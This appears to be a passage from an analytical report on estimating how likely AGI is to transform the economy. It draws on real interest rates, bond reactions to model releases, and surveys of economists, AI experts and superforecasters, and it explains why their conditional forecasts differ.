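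Level 9 may also be easier to reach than TAI. Murphy and colleagues give the printing press and the Industrial Revolution as examples of a "technology of the millennium". Printing changed religion, science and politics in Europe, but world output grew very slowly for centuries afterwards. An expert who expects AI to matter as much as printing need not expect 15% growth, or any measurable acceleration by 2040.

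Averaging alone could account for the whole excess, though a real expectation of transformation without AGI probably contributes too. Comparing each panellist's two answers would show how much. A panellist who gives Level 9 or 10 by 2040 a higher probability than AGI by 2040 must expect either a transformation without AGI or a delay before the panel recognises AGI. If few panellists answered this way, the ratio is above 1 mostly because it compares an average with a median.

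The difference between the LEAP and XPT ratios is not evidence that forecasters have become more confident in AGI's effects since 2022, because the ratios rest on different definitions. The XPT's 29% used a strong definition of AGI and a growth threshold, while LEAP's 1.75 uses a definition of AGI limited to non-physical work and a broad measure of impact. When LEAP repeated its own impact question, the answers changed only slightly. In mid-2025 the experts had given a 32% probability to Level 9 or above.

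### What interest rates can show

Financial markets are another source of forecasts, made by people who lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years. Either belief reduces saving, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

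A standard formula for the real interest rate is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption + annual risk of extinction

where γ is the coefficient of risk aversion. With impatience of 1% a year, a coefficient of 1, consumption growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everybody were certain that consumption was about to grow by 30% a year, it would be 31%. Chow and colleagues count either growth above 30% or human extinction as TAI, so their definition is a broad one that includes the worst catastrophes.

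Chow and colleagues also checked whether real interest rates rise with expected growth. Earlier studies had found a weak link, partly because it is hard to know what inflation investors expected. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and in both, higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise profits but also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them.

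When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in January 2023, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either TAI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have risen since. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. He thinks this rate rules out a confident expectation of 30% growth soon, but that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

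Interest rates also rise surprisingly little in response to a moderate *chance* of TAI. For example, a bond might make one payment in 30 years that would be worthless to an investor if humanity were extinct or everyone were enormously rich. A probability *p* of such an outcome lowers the bond's price by a fraction *p*, which raises its annual return by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30.

| Chance of extinction or enormous wealth within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year rate |
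|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 30% | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

If the 30-year rate would otherwise have been 1.75%, a 26% chance of TAI in this sense would be enough to explain Halperin's 2.75%. Government debt, central banks and the demand for investment also affect rates by a point or more, so nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 25% chance from rates alone. Interest rates are good evidence that investors don't consider TAI nearly certain within 30 years, but only weak evidence about anything more precise.

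The theory may also be wrong about growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brought mostly new goods, such as treatments that reverse ageing, even very rich people might badly want an extra dollar in 2050. They would then have good reason to save now, so interest rates need not rise.

### How bonds respond to new models

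A direct test is to see how interest rates respond to news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term rates *fell*, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern.

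To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and repeated the calculation. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that a change as large as the real one would arise by chance about 4% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release. With 30 days on each side, it would arise about 13% of the time, which is too often for the change to count as clear evidence.

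They then divided the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed around them. The median date for a general AI moved closer for 17 releases and further away for 13. Rates fell clearly only around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. This makes coincidence less likely, but the simple theory predicts the opposite, because faster progress should make both explosive growth and extinction more likely and so push rates up.

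Taken literally, the theory implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Thirty such releases would lower expected annual growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic about the economy during an AI boom. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large, and discuss several other explanations.

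Bond rates could fall if AI enriches shareholders while other savers expect lower wages and buy bonds for safety. They could also fall if the wealthy save a large share of their gains from AI and put some of that money into bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances, because tax revenue rises with output and most spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, which would lower ordinary bond rates by about 0.7 percentage points if markets took full account of it. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which one would expect to fall if the debt had become much safer.

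The type of model also seems to matter. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Long-term rates moved in opposite directions after open and closed releases, so the combined effect of AI news may be smaller than an estimate based on closed releases alone.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, asked whether AI could explain why estimates of the long-run US real interest rate have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. Over the three days around each AI release, added together, each of four such estimates fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

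A Reuters columnist argues the opposite, that an expected surge in productivity and trillions of dollars of AI investment are pushing rates up. Both views could be right, because investment in data centres builds up over months and a method that covers only the days around model releases would miss most of its effect. Christensen and Rudebusch also followed the two earlier studies in choosing release dates, so their result does not independently confirm that AI news lowers rates.

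### From prices to P(TAI|AGI)

Interest rates could at best reveal P(TAI), not the probability that AGI would be transformative. Bondholders care whether the economy grows explosively or humanity dies out, and have no separate reason to care whether a system that meets some definition of AGI came first. If investors put the chance of TAI within 30 years at 9%, they might think AGI is 90% likely and has a 10% chance of being transformative, or that AGI is 10% likely and has a 90% chance of being transformative. Both beliefs produce the same bond prices, as do many others that include transformation without AGI.

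News about AGI could in principle separate them. If a new model changes the probability of AGI and nothing else, then

change in P(TAI) = [P(TAI|AGI) − P(TAI|no AGI)] × change in P(AGI)

Suppose a release raised the probability of AGI by 2050 from 40% to 45%, and bond prices implied that the probability of TAI had risen from 20% to 23%. The term in brackets would be 3/5, so P(TAI|AGI) would be at least 60%.

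The response of bonds to new models can't be turned into an estimate of P(TAI|AGI) as long as other effects on rates are large enough to reverse its sign. Rates fell around the releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer, so under the simple theory the term in brackets would be negative, and building AGI would make a transformation *less* likely. It is much more plausible that something else lowered rates, such as newly rich shareholders buying bonds.

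## Asking forecasters the conditional question directly

A more direct method is to ask forecasters to assume that AGI exists and then forecast the consequences. This avoids dividing one forecast by another, but forecasters have to imagine a world that many of them consider unlikely, and their answers depend heavily on which consequence the question names.

### Growth after rapid AI progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour, with prizes for the best explanations. Two of the co-authors, Philip Trammell and Basil Halperin, have worked on models in which AI causes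 explosive growth, so the team had not dismissed the idea.

Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take an experienced person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | Better than any freelance engineer |
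| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario also includes most physical tasks, so it describes a stronger AGI than LEAP's definition does. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe capabilities, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay real use. Respondents therefore had to account for these obstacles themselves, as anyone estimating P(TAI|AGI) must.

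They then forecast average annual growth of the US economy for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049. The table shows the medians for the later period. The last two columns are conditional on the rapid scenario.

| Forecasters | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | 10th to 90th percentile | Chance of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 5.6% |
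| Public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 7.4% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 10.4% |

The median economist expects the US economy to grow 3.5% a year if machines outperform people at most tasks. At that rate, it would double in 20 years. Growth was slightly faster during the post-war boom, at about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

Growth above 15% or 30% must be less likely than growth above 10%, so if TAI means average US growth of at least 15% in the late 2040s, the economists' P(TAI|AGI) is below 5%. The superforecasters' figure is below 5.6%, far less than the 29% from dividing their medians in the survey after the XPT. The 29% figure covers the world economy and counts even a single year of fast growth by 2070, so the two figures don't directly conflict.

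The respondents' other answers show what kind of economy they had in mind. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% in early 2026 to 55% in 2050, with 6% of the labour force unemployed. A little over half of all adults would still have jobs. Workers would receive 45% of output, down from 55%. Economists expect people to use generative AI in 62% of their working hours by 2050, while superforecasters expect only 33%. These numbers are surprising for an economy that has had machines better than people at most tasks for 20 years, unless laws, habits or employers keep the machines from doing most of the work.

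### Why respondents expected modest growth

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as the reason for their modest forecasts. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has before.

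Several of these reasons are stronger for the earlier period than for the later one. One economist expected little change by 2030 because companies would first have to build power plants and robots. That is convincing for 2030, but by 2045 they would have had another 15 years to build. An ageing population also matters much less if robots can work in any factory, because they would relieve the shortage of workers.

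Slow adoption is the strongest of the reasons. If AI took as long to adopt as electricity did, the delay would last well beyond 2049, although AI this capable could do much of its own installation.

Superforecasters relied mainly on historical growth rates. This usually works well and probably explains much of their success with short-range questions, but it is less helpful here because the question assumes AGI, which has never existed. Past growth rates are good evidence about the next five years, but they come from an economy that depends on human labour, so they are much weaker evidence about one that can manufacture its workers.

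Some economists also thought rapid progress could end in war, social collapse or the loss of control over AI. One wrote that it might destroy most of human civilisation and reduce growth to zero. Such fears lower growth forecasts, so the survey understates P(TAI|AGI) under the broad definition, though the size of the effect can't be worked out from growth forecasts alone.

The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 emphasised scientific breakthroughs. Many economists with lower forecasts agreed that AI could add most to growth through research. One expected moderate effects in every scenario except through innovation, where faster AI progress "would be a game changer". This is the feedback loop that drives most models of explosive growth, so the two groups seem to disagree more about its strength than its existence. Some respondents with high forecasts also doubted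 that US output would remain a useful measure. They asked, for example, whether production in space would count, or whether the United States would still exist.

### The missing 15 years

A more basic problem is that nobody forecast growth between 2030 and 2044, the first 15 years after the rapid scenario. If the economy grew by 25% a year from 2032 to 2042 and then slowed as it ran into bottlenecks, it would be about nine times as large by 2042, which is a transformation by almost any standard. A forecaster who expected this could still have answered 3.5% for 2045–2049. The forecasts for the earlier period don't help, because that period ends before the date at which the scenario describes AI.

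None of the common explanations suggests that many respondents expected such a burst. Karger and colleagues assume that growth changes steadily between the two periods. On that assumption, the US economy in 2050 is 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast, which is about how much it has grown since 2016. A forecaster who uses these results for P(TAI|AGI) relies on the same assumption.

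The restriction to the United States probably matters less. Factories and power stations might spread faster in other countries, which could make world output grow faster than US output. But the United States has many of the leading AI companies and produces about a quarter of world output. If US output grew by only 3.5%, output in the rest of the world would have to grow by nearly 19% for world output to grow by 15%.

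### What three percentiles can show

Karger and colleagues asked each person for a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. To estimate the chance of growth above 10%, they fitted a normal curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. This works reasonably well near the middle of a forecast, but the chance of extreme growth depends on the shape of the curve.

The median economist's answers illustrate this. A normal curve with a median of 3.5% and a 90th percentile of 7% puts the probability of growth above 15% at about 1 in 80,000. A lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, fits the same two numbers but puts it at about 1 in 280. The economists' median answer for the 10th percentile was 1%, which is between the normal curve's 0% and the lognormal curve's 1.75%, so it doesn't clearly support either curve.

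On these curves, an economist who gave the median answers would put the chance of growth above 10% at only about 1% to 3%. Much of the published 5% must therefore come from a minority who expect far faster growth.

Karger and colleagues also capped extreme values at 10% growth so that a few very high forecasts would not dominate their measure of overall uncertainty. They note that some experts' forecasts were well above the cap. The pooled results therefore show how much probability lies above 10%, but not how much lies above 15% or 30%, the thresholds most definitions of TAI use.

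The published 10.4% for AI experts is probably too low even for growth above 10%. A quarter of the AI experts gave a median of 10% or more in the rapid scenario. Each of them therefore saw at least a 50% chance that growth would reach 10%, so they alone should add about 12.5 percentage points to the group's average. The cap may explain the difference, or the high forecasters may have been among those whose answers did not fit a consistent set of curves.

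The uncapped answers also set a lower limit on the average probability that AI experts gave to growth above 15%. A quarter of them had a 90th percentile of 15.9% or higher, so each expert in that quarter gave at least a 10% chance to growth above 15.9%. The average across the whole group must therefore be at least 2.5%. The true average could be several times higher, because this calculation uses the minimum of 10% for that quarter and zero for everyone else.

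### Whether respondents accepted the premise

A conditional forecast is useful only if forecasters assume the condition when they answer, and it is hard to reason carefully about a scenario one doesn't expect. Most of these forecasters considered the rapid scenario unlikely, and the median economist gave it a 10% chance.

Their written explanations show that some changed the scenario, most often by assuming that AI would progress faster at cognitive work and slower in robotics than it described. Slower robotics would limit growth more than any other change, because it makes physical work a bottleneck again. These people were in effect forecasting the effects of something closer to LEAP's AGI. Karger and colleagues think the problem was limited, but they do not give separate growth forecasts for people who kept to the description.

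Respondents also had to choose the scenario that *best matched* the state of AI. The rapid scenario therefore covers any outcome closer to it than to the moderate scenario, including AI that falls somewhat short of the description and AI far beyond it, so two respondents could both assume rapid progress but imagine very different systems.

Some answers were also inconsistent. A person's overall forecast should be the average of their forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance, and thinks growth in it could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, cannot also be nearly certain that growth will be between 2% and 3%. For growth in 2045–2049, about 16% of economists, 13% of AI experts, 9% of superforecasters and 41% of the public gave answers that no consistent set of curves fitted. The assumed shape of the curves may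 explain some of these failures, but the public's conditional forecasts still deserve less weight than the other groups'.

### Who answered, and what they saw

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, a response rate of 3%. After checking qualifications, they kept 121. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had chosen for its prominence, which included Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were also younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference, but it cannot correct for any difference in opinion about AI between people willing to spend a working day on the survey and those who declined.

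The low forecasts are unlikely to be an accident of who replied, because a second sample gave similar ones. In February 2026, 231 experts on LEAP's panel answered a shorter version of the survey. In the rapid scenario, their median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 were 4.0% for economists and 6.0% for AI experts, and LEAP's superforecasters gave 3.4%. The median LEAP economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main survey, but expected only slightly more growth from it. The two surveys asked largely the same questions, however, so the questions could still explain the low forecasts.

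The charts of past growth that respondents saw while answering may have influenced their forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have kept too close to this history. A chart on which growth never passes 6% makes a forecast of 5% look bold and one of 30% look implausible. The 2018 survey of economists that Davidson discusses had the same weakness.

Other research suggests that such reference points can change estimates enormously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples. Professional economists are probably less easily swayed, and a growth forecast can vary less than a tiny probability. But even a twofold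 effect would matter, since it could turn a 5% chance of very fast growth into 10%.

### When AI researchers forecast technology instead

Grace and colleagues put a different conditional question to people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Their October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those they reached. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This question, too, was about whether such machines are feasible, not whether they are adopted.

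The researchers gave a median 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after such machines became feasible, and a median 80% chance that it would be dramatically faster after 30 years. If the annual chance of the speedup were constant between those dates, the probability would be about 46% within ten years and 67% within 20. Estimates can therefore range from 20% to 80% depending only on the deadline.

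The medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two surveys, the date by which respondents gave machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Researchers apparently expected it sooner without changing their view of what would follow.

Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI did nearly all research and development. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct. Respondents gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

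These answers are far more optimistic about AI's effects than the growth forecasts. Part of the difference comes from the condition, because machines that can do *every* task leave no bottlenecks in human work, and 30 years is longer than the 15 to 19 in the other survey. The outcome being forecast also matters, because technology could advance dramatically while output grew slowly if new inventions took decades to spread or improved life in ways that national accounts miss.

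The wording of the outcome probably matters too. A person can agree that progress would be "dramatically" faster without deciding whether that means twice as fast or 20 times. US productivity growth from better technology and organisation is about 1% a year. An economist would consider doubling that dramatic, and the median economist forecasts 2.0% for 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario. Economic growth would still be far below 15%. The 80% is therefore evidence that AI researchers expect large effects, but it isn't an estimate of P(TAI|AGI) under a growth definition.

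Small changes in wording moved other answers in the same survey by decades. Respondents asked when machines could do every *task* gave a 50% chance by 2047, while others asked about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Nobody asked the conditional question about full automation of occupations, so there is no way to know whether the answers would have changed as much.

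### A gap that faster AI progress did not close

If people disagreed mainly because they expected different amounts of AI progress, their estimates should move closer together when they all assume the same amount. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in August 2025 in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

The first question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. The answer would be yes if "effective compute" grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of computation used and the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computation, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

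Experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of their disagreement about AI research disappeared.

But experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the effects on the world. Participants estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When asked to assume that AI progress sped up threefold or even tenfold, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the experts' estimates remained far higher.

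The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI existed, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether the speed-up meant that AGI existed. They also doubted that AGI would have such effects, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention. Some of the gap is therefore about definitions, but the doubt about AGI's effects is about P(TAI|AGI) itself.

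The size of the gap is weak evidence about forecasts of 15% or 30% growth. An economy could grow by 30% a year for decades without its energy use doubling in any single year, so a superforecaster could give the energy event a probability of 0.5% and explosive growth 20% without contradiction. Conversely, a disaster as bad as COVID-19 would not necessarily be transformative.

METR calls the results only suggestive. With eight experts, the median is the average of the middle two answers, and recruiting one or two different people could change it a lot. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, though all had some experience forecasting AI. The pilot is better evidence of a difference in how the two kinds of forecaster reason about AI's effects than of what either group as a whole believes.

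### When a share of votes is not a probability

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, used the same three scenarios, but its wording was disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity.

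Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of AI so powerful that everybody votes for the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody does. Another is certain that progress will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will vote for the rapid scenario. Both might answer 23%, but the second thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will choose that scenario. In December 2025 the Institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

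Critics also objected that the slow scenario already describes a good deal of progress, and that panellists could not choose anything lower. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" means the slow scenario also covers slower progress, and the rapid scenario also covers faster progress. That answers the complaint about missing options, but it also confirms that "rapid" can cover a wide range of AI.

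Neither objection affects a growth forecast that assumes the rapid scenario, because that forecast doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is. The objections matter when someone multiplies the forecast probability by the probability of the scenario. A 23% chance of rapid progress and a 10% chance that it leads to growth above 10% would give a 2.3% chance of both. If the 23% is a share of votes, the product has no clear meaning.

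A better survey would ask for the probability that world output rises by 15%, and by 30%, in at least one year within 10 years, and within 20 years, of the arrival of a precisely described AGI. It would ask about catastrophe separately, and it would show the chart of past growth to a random half of the respondents. If the half without the chart gave much higher probabilities, that would suggest the low forecasts were due more to the chart than to respondents' economic reasoning.

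## Finding out why two estimates differ

Published values of P(TAI|AGI) range from under 2% to over 90%, but few are for the same event. The table lists the main ones. "Direct" means the forecaster assumed AGI and then estimated its effects, and "implied" means the number comes from other forecasts or remarks. The 90% for growth comes from Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), in which a superforecaster who took part in the survey by Karger and colleagues disagreed sharply with the survey's results.

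| Source | What AGI means | What TAI means | Deadline | P(TAI\|AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | The algorithms exist and can learn faster than people | Machines do nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour | 2043 | Under 2%, implied |
| XPT superforecasters | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | World output 15% above its earlier peak | 2100 | 4%, implied |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 | US growth averages over 10% | 2045–2049 | 5%, direct |
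| Karger and colleagues, AI experts | The same | The same | 2045–2049 | 10%, direct |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Technological progress is dramatically faster | 2 years after AGI | 20%, direct |
| XPT superforecasters | Cheap substitutes for all human labour, or something as profound | World output 15% above its earlier peak | 2070 | 29%, implied |
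| Snodin | A significant fraction of cognitive tasks, at human cost | Catastrophe, growth above 20% or another change of course | None given | 43%, direct |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Widespread automation | World output 30% above its earlier peak | 2100 | At least 50%, implied |
| Davidson | AI that can do any remote job | Growth above 30% for over ten years | Starts by 2100 | 60%, direct |
| XPT domain experts | Cheap substitutes for all human labour, or something as profound | World output 15% above its earlier peak | 2070 | 75%, implied |
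| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Technological progress is dramatically faster | 30 years after AGI | 80%, direct |
| Bayesian Investor | Moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | US growth averages over 11% | 2030–2050 | About 90%, implied |
| Shulman | Something like human minds but better, in large numbers | As for Snodin | None given | At least 90%, implied |
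| LEAP experts | AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | As important as agriculture | 2040 | 160%, implied |

The last figure can't be a probability, which shows how misleading an implied number can be.

### Aligning the questions

It is best to align the two estimates' definitions first, then their deadlines, then compare their inputs one at a time, and only then ask whose evidence and judgement deserve more trust. Anyone who starts by asking whom to trust may dismiss a forecaster as wrong when they were answering a different question.

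Aligning the definitions behind two estimates can widen the gap between them as well as narrow it. Davidson's 60% is for growth above 30% that lasts more than ten years, a much harder test than the economists' 10% over five years. On their test his number would be higher, perhaps as high as 76%, because he gives another 16% to growth that passes 5% but never reaches 30%. Using the economists' deadline would lower his number, since he allows until 2100 for the growth to start.

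Two estimates can also differ because only one is conditional. Karger and colleagues describe Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds as the chance of explosive growth *if* AI can broadly replace human labour. But Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds to automation and explosive growth both happening, so their probability of explosive growth given automation is higher.

### A 5% and a 90%

The economists' 5% and Bayesian Investor's 90% are useful to compare because both the economists and Bayesian Investor read the same three scenarios and forecast the growth of the same economy. The difference between their thresholds, 10% and 11%, is small enough to ignore.

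The conditions differ more. The economists assumed rapid AI progress, but Bayesian Investor gave an overall forecast, with a 3% chance of slow progress, 48% of moderate and 49% of rapid. Even if growth above 11% were certain under slow and moderate progress, it would need a probability of at least 80% under rapid progress for its overall probability to reach 90%. The probability under rapid progress is probably above 90%, since faster AI progress should not make fast growth less likely.

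The forecasts also cover different periods. Bayesian Investor forecast average growth from 2030 to 2050, and expected growth to be higher in the last five years than over the whole period. Using the economists' period would therefore widen the gap slightly. Differences in the question explain almost none of the gap.

The next step is to compare inputs. Neither side published all of its inputs, so the probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method. Each probability applies only if the conditions above it hold.

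| Condition for growth above 10% in 2045–2049 | Economist | Bayesian Investor | Economist's total after adopting the other's figure | Bayesian Investor's total after adopting the other's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2030, AI and robots become able to replace most human labour | 50% | 98% | 10% | 46% |
| Firms use them widely by 2045 | 40% | 97% | 12% | 37% |
| No scarce input, law or lack of demand keeps growth below 10% | 25% | 95% | 19% | 24% |
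| All three | 5% | 90% | | |

The economist's estimate would stay below 20% after adopting Bayesian Investor's probability for any one condition, while Bayesian Investor's estimate would fall by about half or more after adopting any one of the economist's. Each side can therefore judge the importance of the same disagreement differently. Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities is fairer, because logarithms add when probabilities multiply. Measured this way, the third condition accounts for 46% of the gap, the second for 31% and the first for 23%, whichever side one starts from.

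The written explanations give some idea of the inputs forecasters actually used. Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s, whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, and thought the speed of building robots would then limit growth. An economist in the survey disagreed with Bayesian Investor about the third condition, and thought growth would fall again once industries had adopted AI and used up the easier gains. Bayesian Investor replied that human-level AI has the same effect as a fast-growing population, so growth need not return to its old rate. Bayesian Investor also suspected that many respondents imagined AI progress stopping soon after 2030, which would be a disagreement about the first condition.

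### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI itself will improve, and much less about how quickly firms adopt it or how easily it replaces human work. The gap between Daron Acemoglu's low estimate and Trammell and Korinek's models of explosive growth supports his view. Both use similar economic theory, but Acemoglu applies it to AI tools, while Trammell and Korinek apply it to full automation.

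Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing up the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of their economists' growth forecasts. They fitted one curve to each economist's overall forecast and another to the economist's forecast for the rapid scenario. From these curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they calculated the economist's implied forecast for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.

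They then imagined a lottery with three draws. The first picks a scenario (rapid or not), the second picks an economist, and the third picks a growth rate from that economist's forecast for that scenario. The resulting growth rates for 2025–2029 have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and their variance has four sources.

| Source of variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
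| Economists expect different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% |

Disagreement about effects is roughly 50 times as large as disagreement about capabilities, though each economist's own uncertainty is far larger than both. For 2045–2049, disagreement about effects accounts for 19.4% and disagreement about capabilities for 0.3%.

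The 0.3% is so small partly because these economists expected little extra growth from rapid AI progress. It can be written as

variance from disagreement about capabilities = variance of the probabilities given to rapid progress × (extra growth expected from rapid progress)²

The published shares imply that the extra growth was only about one percentage point. If it had been ten points, the same disagreement about the probability of rapid progress would have produced about a hundred times as much variance, more than disagreement about effects produces now. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which disagreement about probability matters more. Two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% if progress is rapid, and put the probability of rapid progress at 40% and 10%. Their disagreement about probability accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about effects for only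 3%.

The result explains why these economists differed. Cunningham could still be right about people who all expect AGI to cause explosive growth, but he can't be right about everyone unless the people who read the same scenario imagined very different AI.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have departed from the description, which the method would count as disagreement about economics. They think the effect was small because most of the respondents who did this made the same change, assuming slower robots.

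That is a fair defence for forecasts of 2030 but a weaker one for 2050. The scenarios stop in 2030, so two economists can both assume rapid progress and still give very different forecasts for the 2040s if one expects AI to stall in 2031 and the other expects it to be far beyond people by 2035. Bayesian Investor thinks assumptions differed little about early 2030 but a great deal about later years. The AI experts' answers fit this, since different expectations within the same scenario made up 14% of the variance for 2025–2029 and 31% for 2045–2049, though disagreement about economics could also grow with time.

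Over longer periods, the distinction between AI's capabilities and its adoption blurs. If AI can start and run companies, as Bayesian Investor expects, the speed of adoption depends on what AI can do.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who thought AI very dangerous and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, forecast and argued with one another, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

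The sceptics and the worried participants hardly disagreed about whether AGI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace people as the main force that determines the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. That question is close to Karnofsky's test of a world in which people no longer drive events. By that test, the typical sceptic expected AGI this century and a transformation more than three centuries later.

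The two groups disagreed about how long AI would take to go from matching people to far surpassing them, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics also thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Part of the dispute was therefore about what AI would be able to do after AGI, which a forecast that assumes only "AGI" does not specify.

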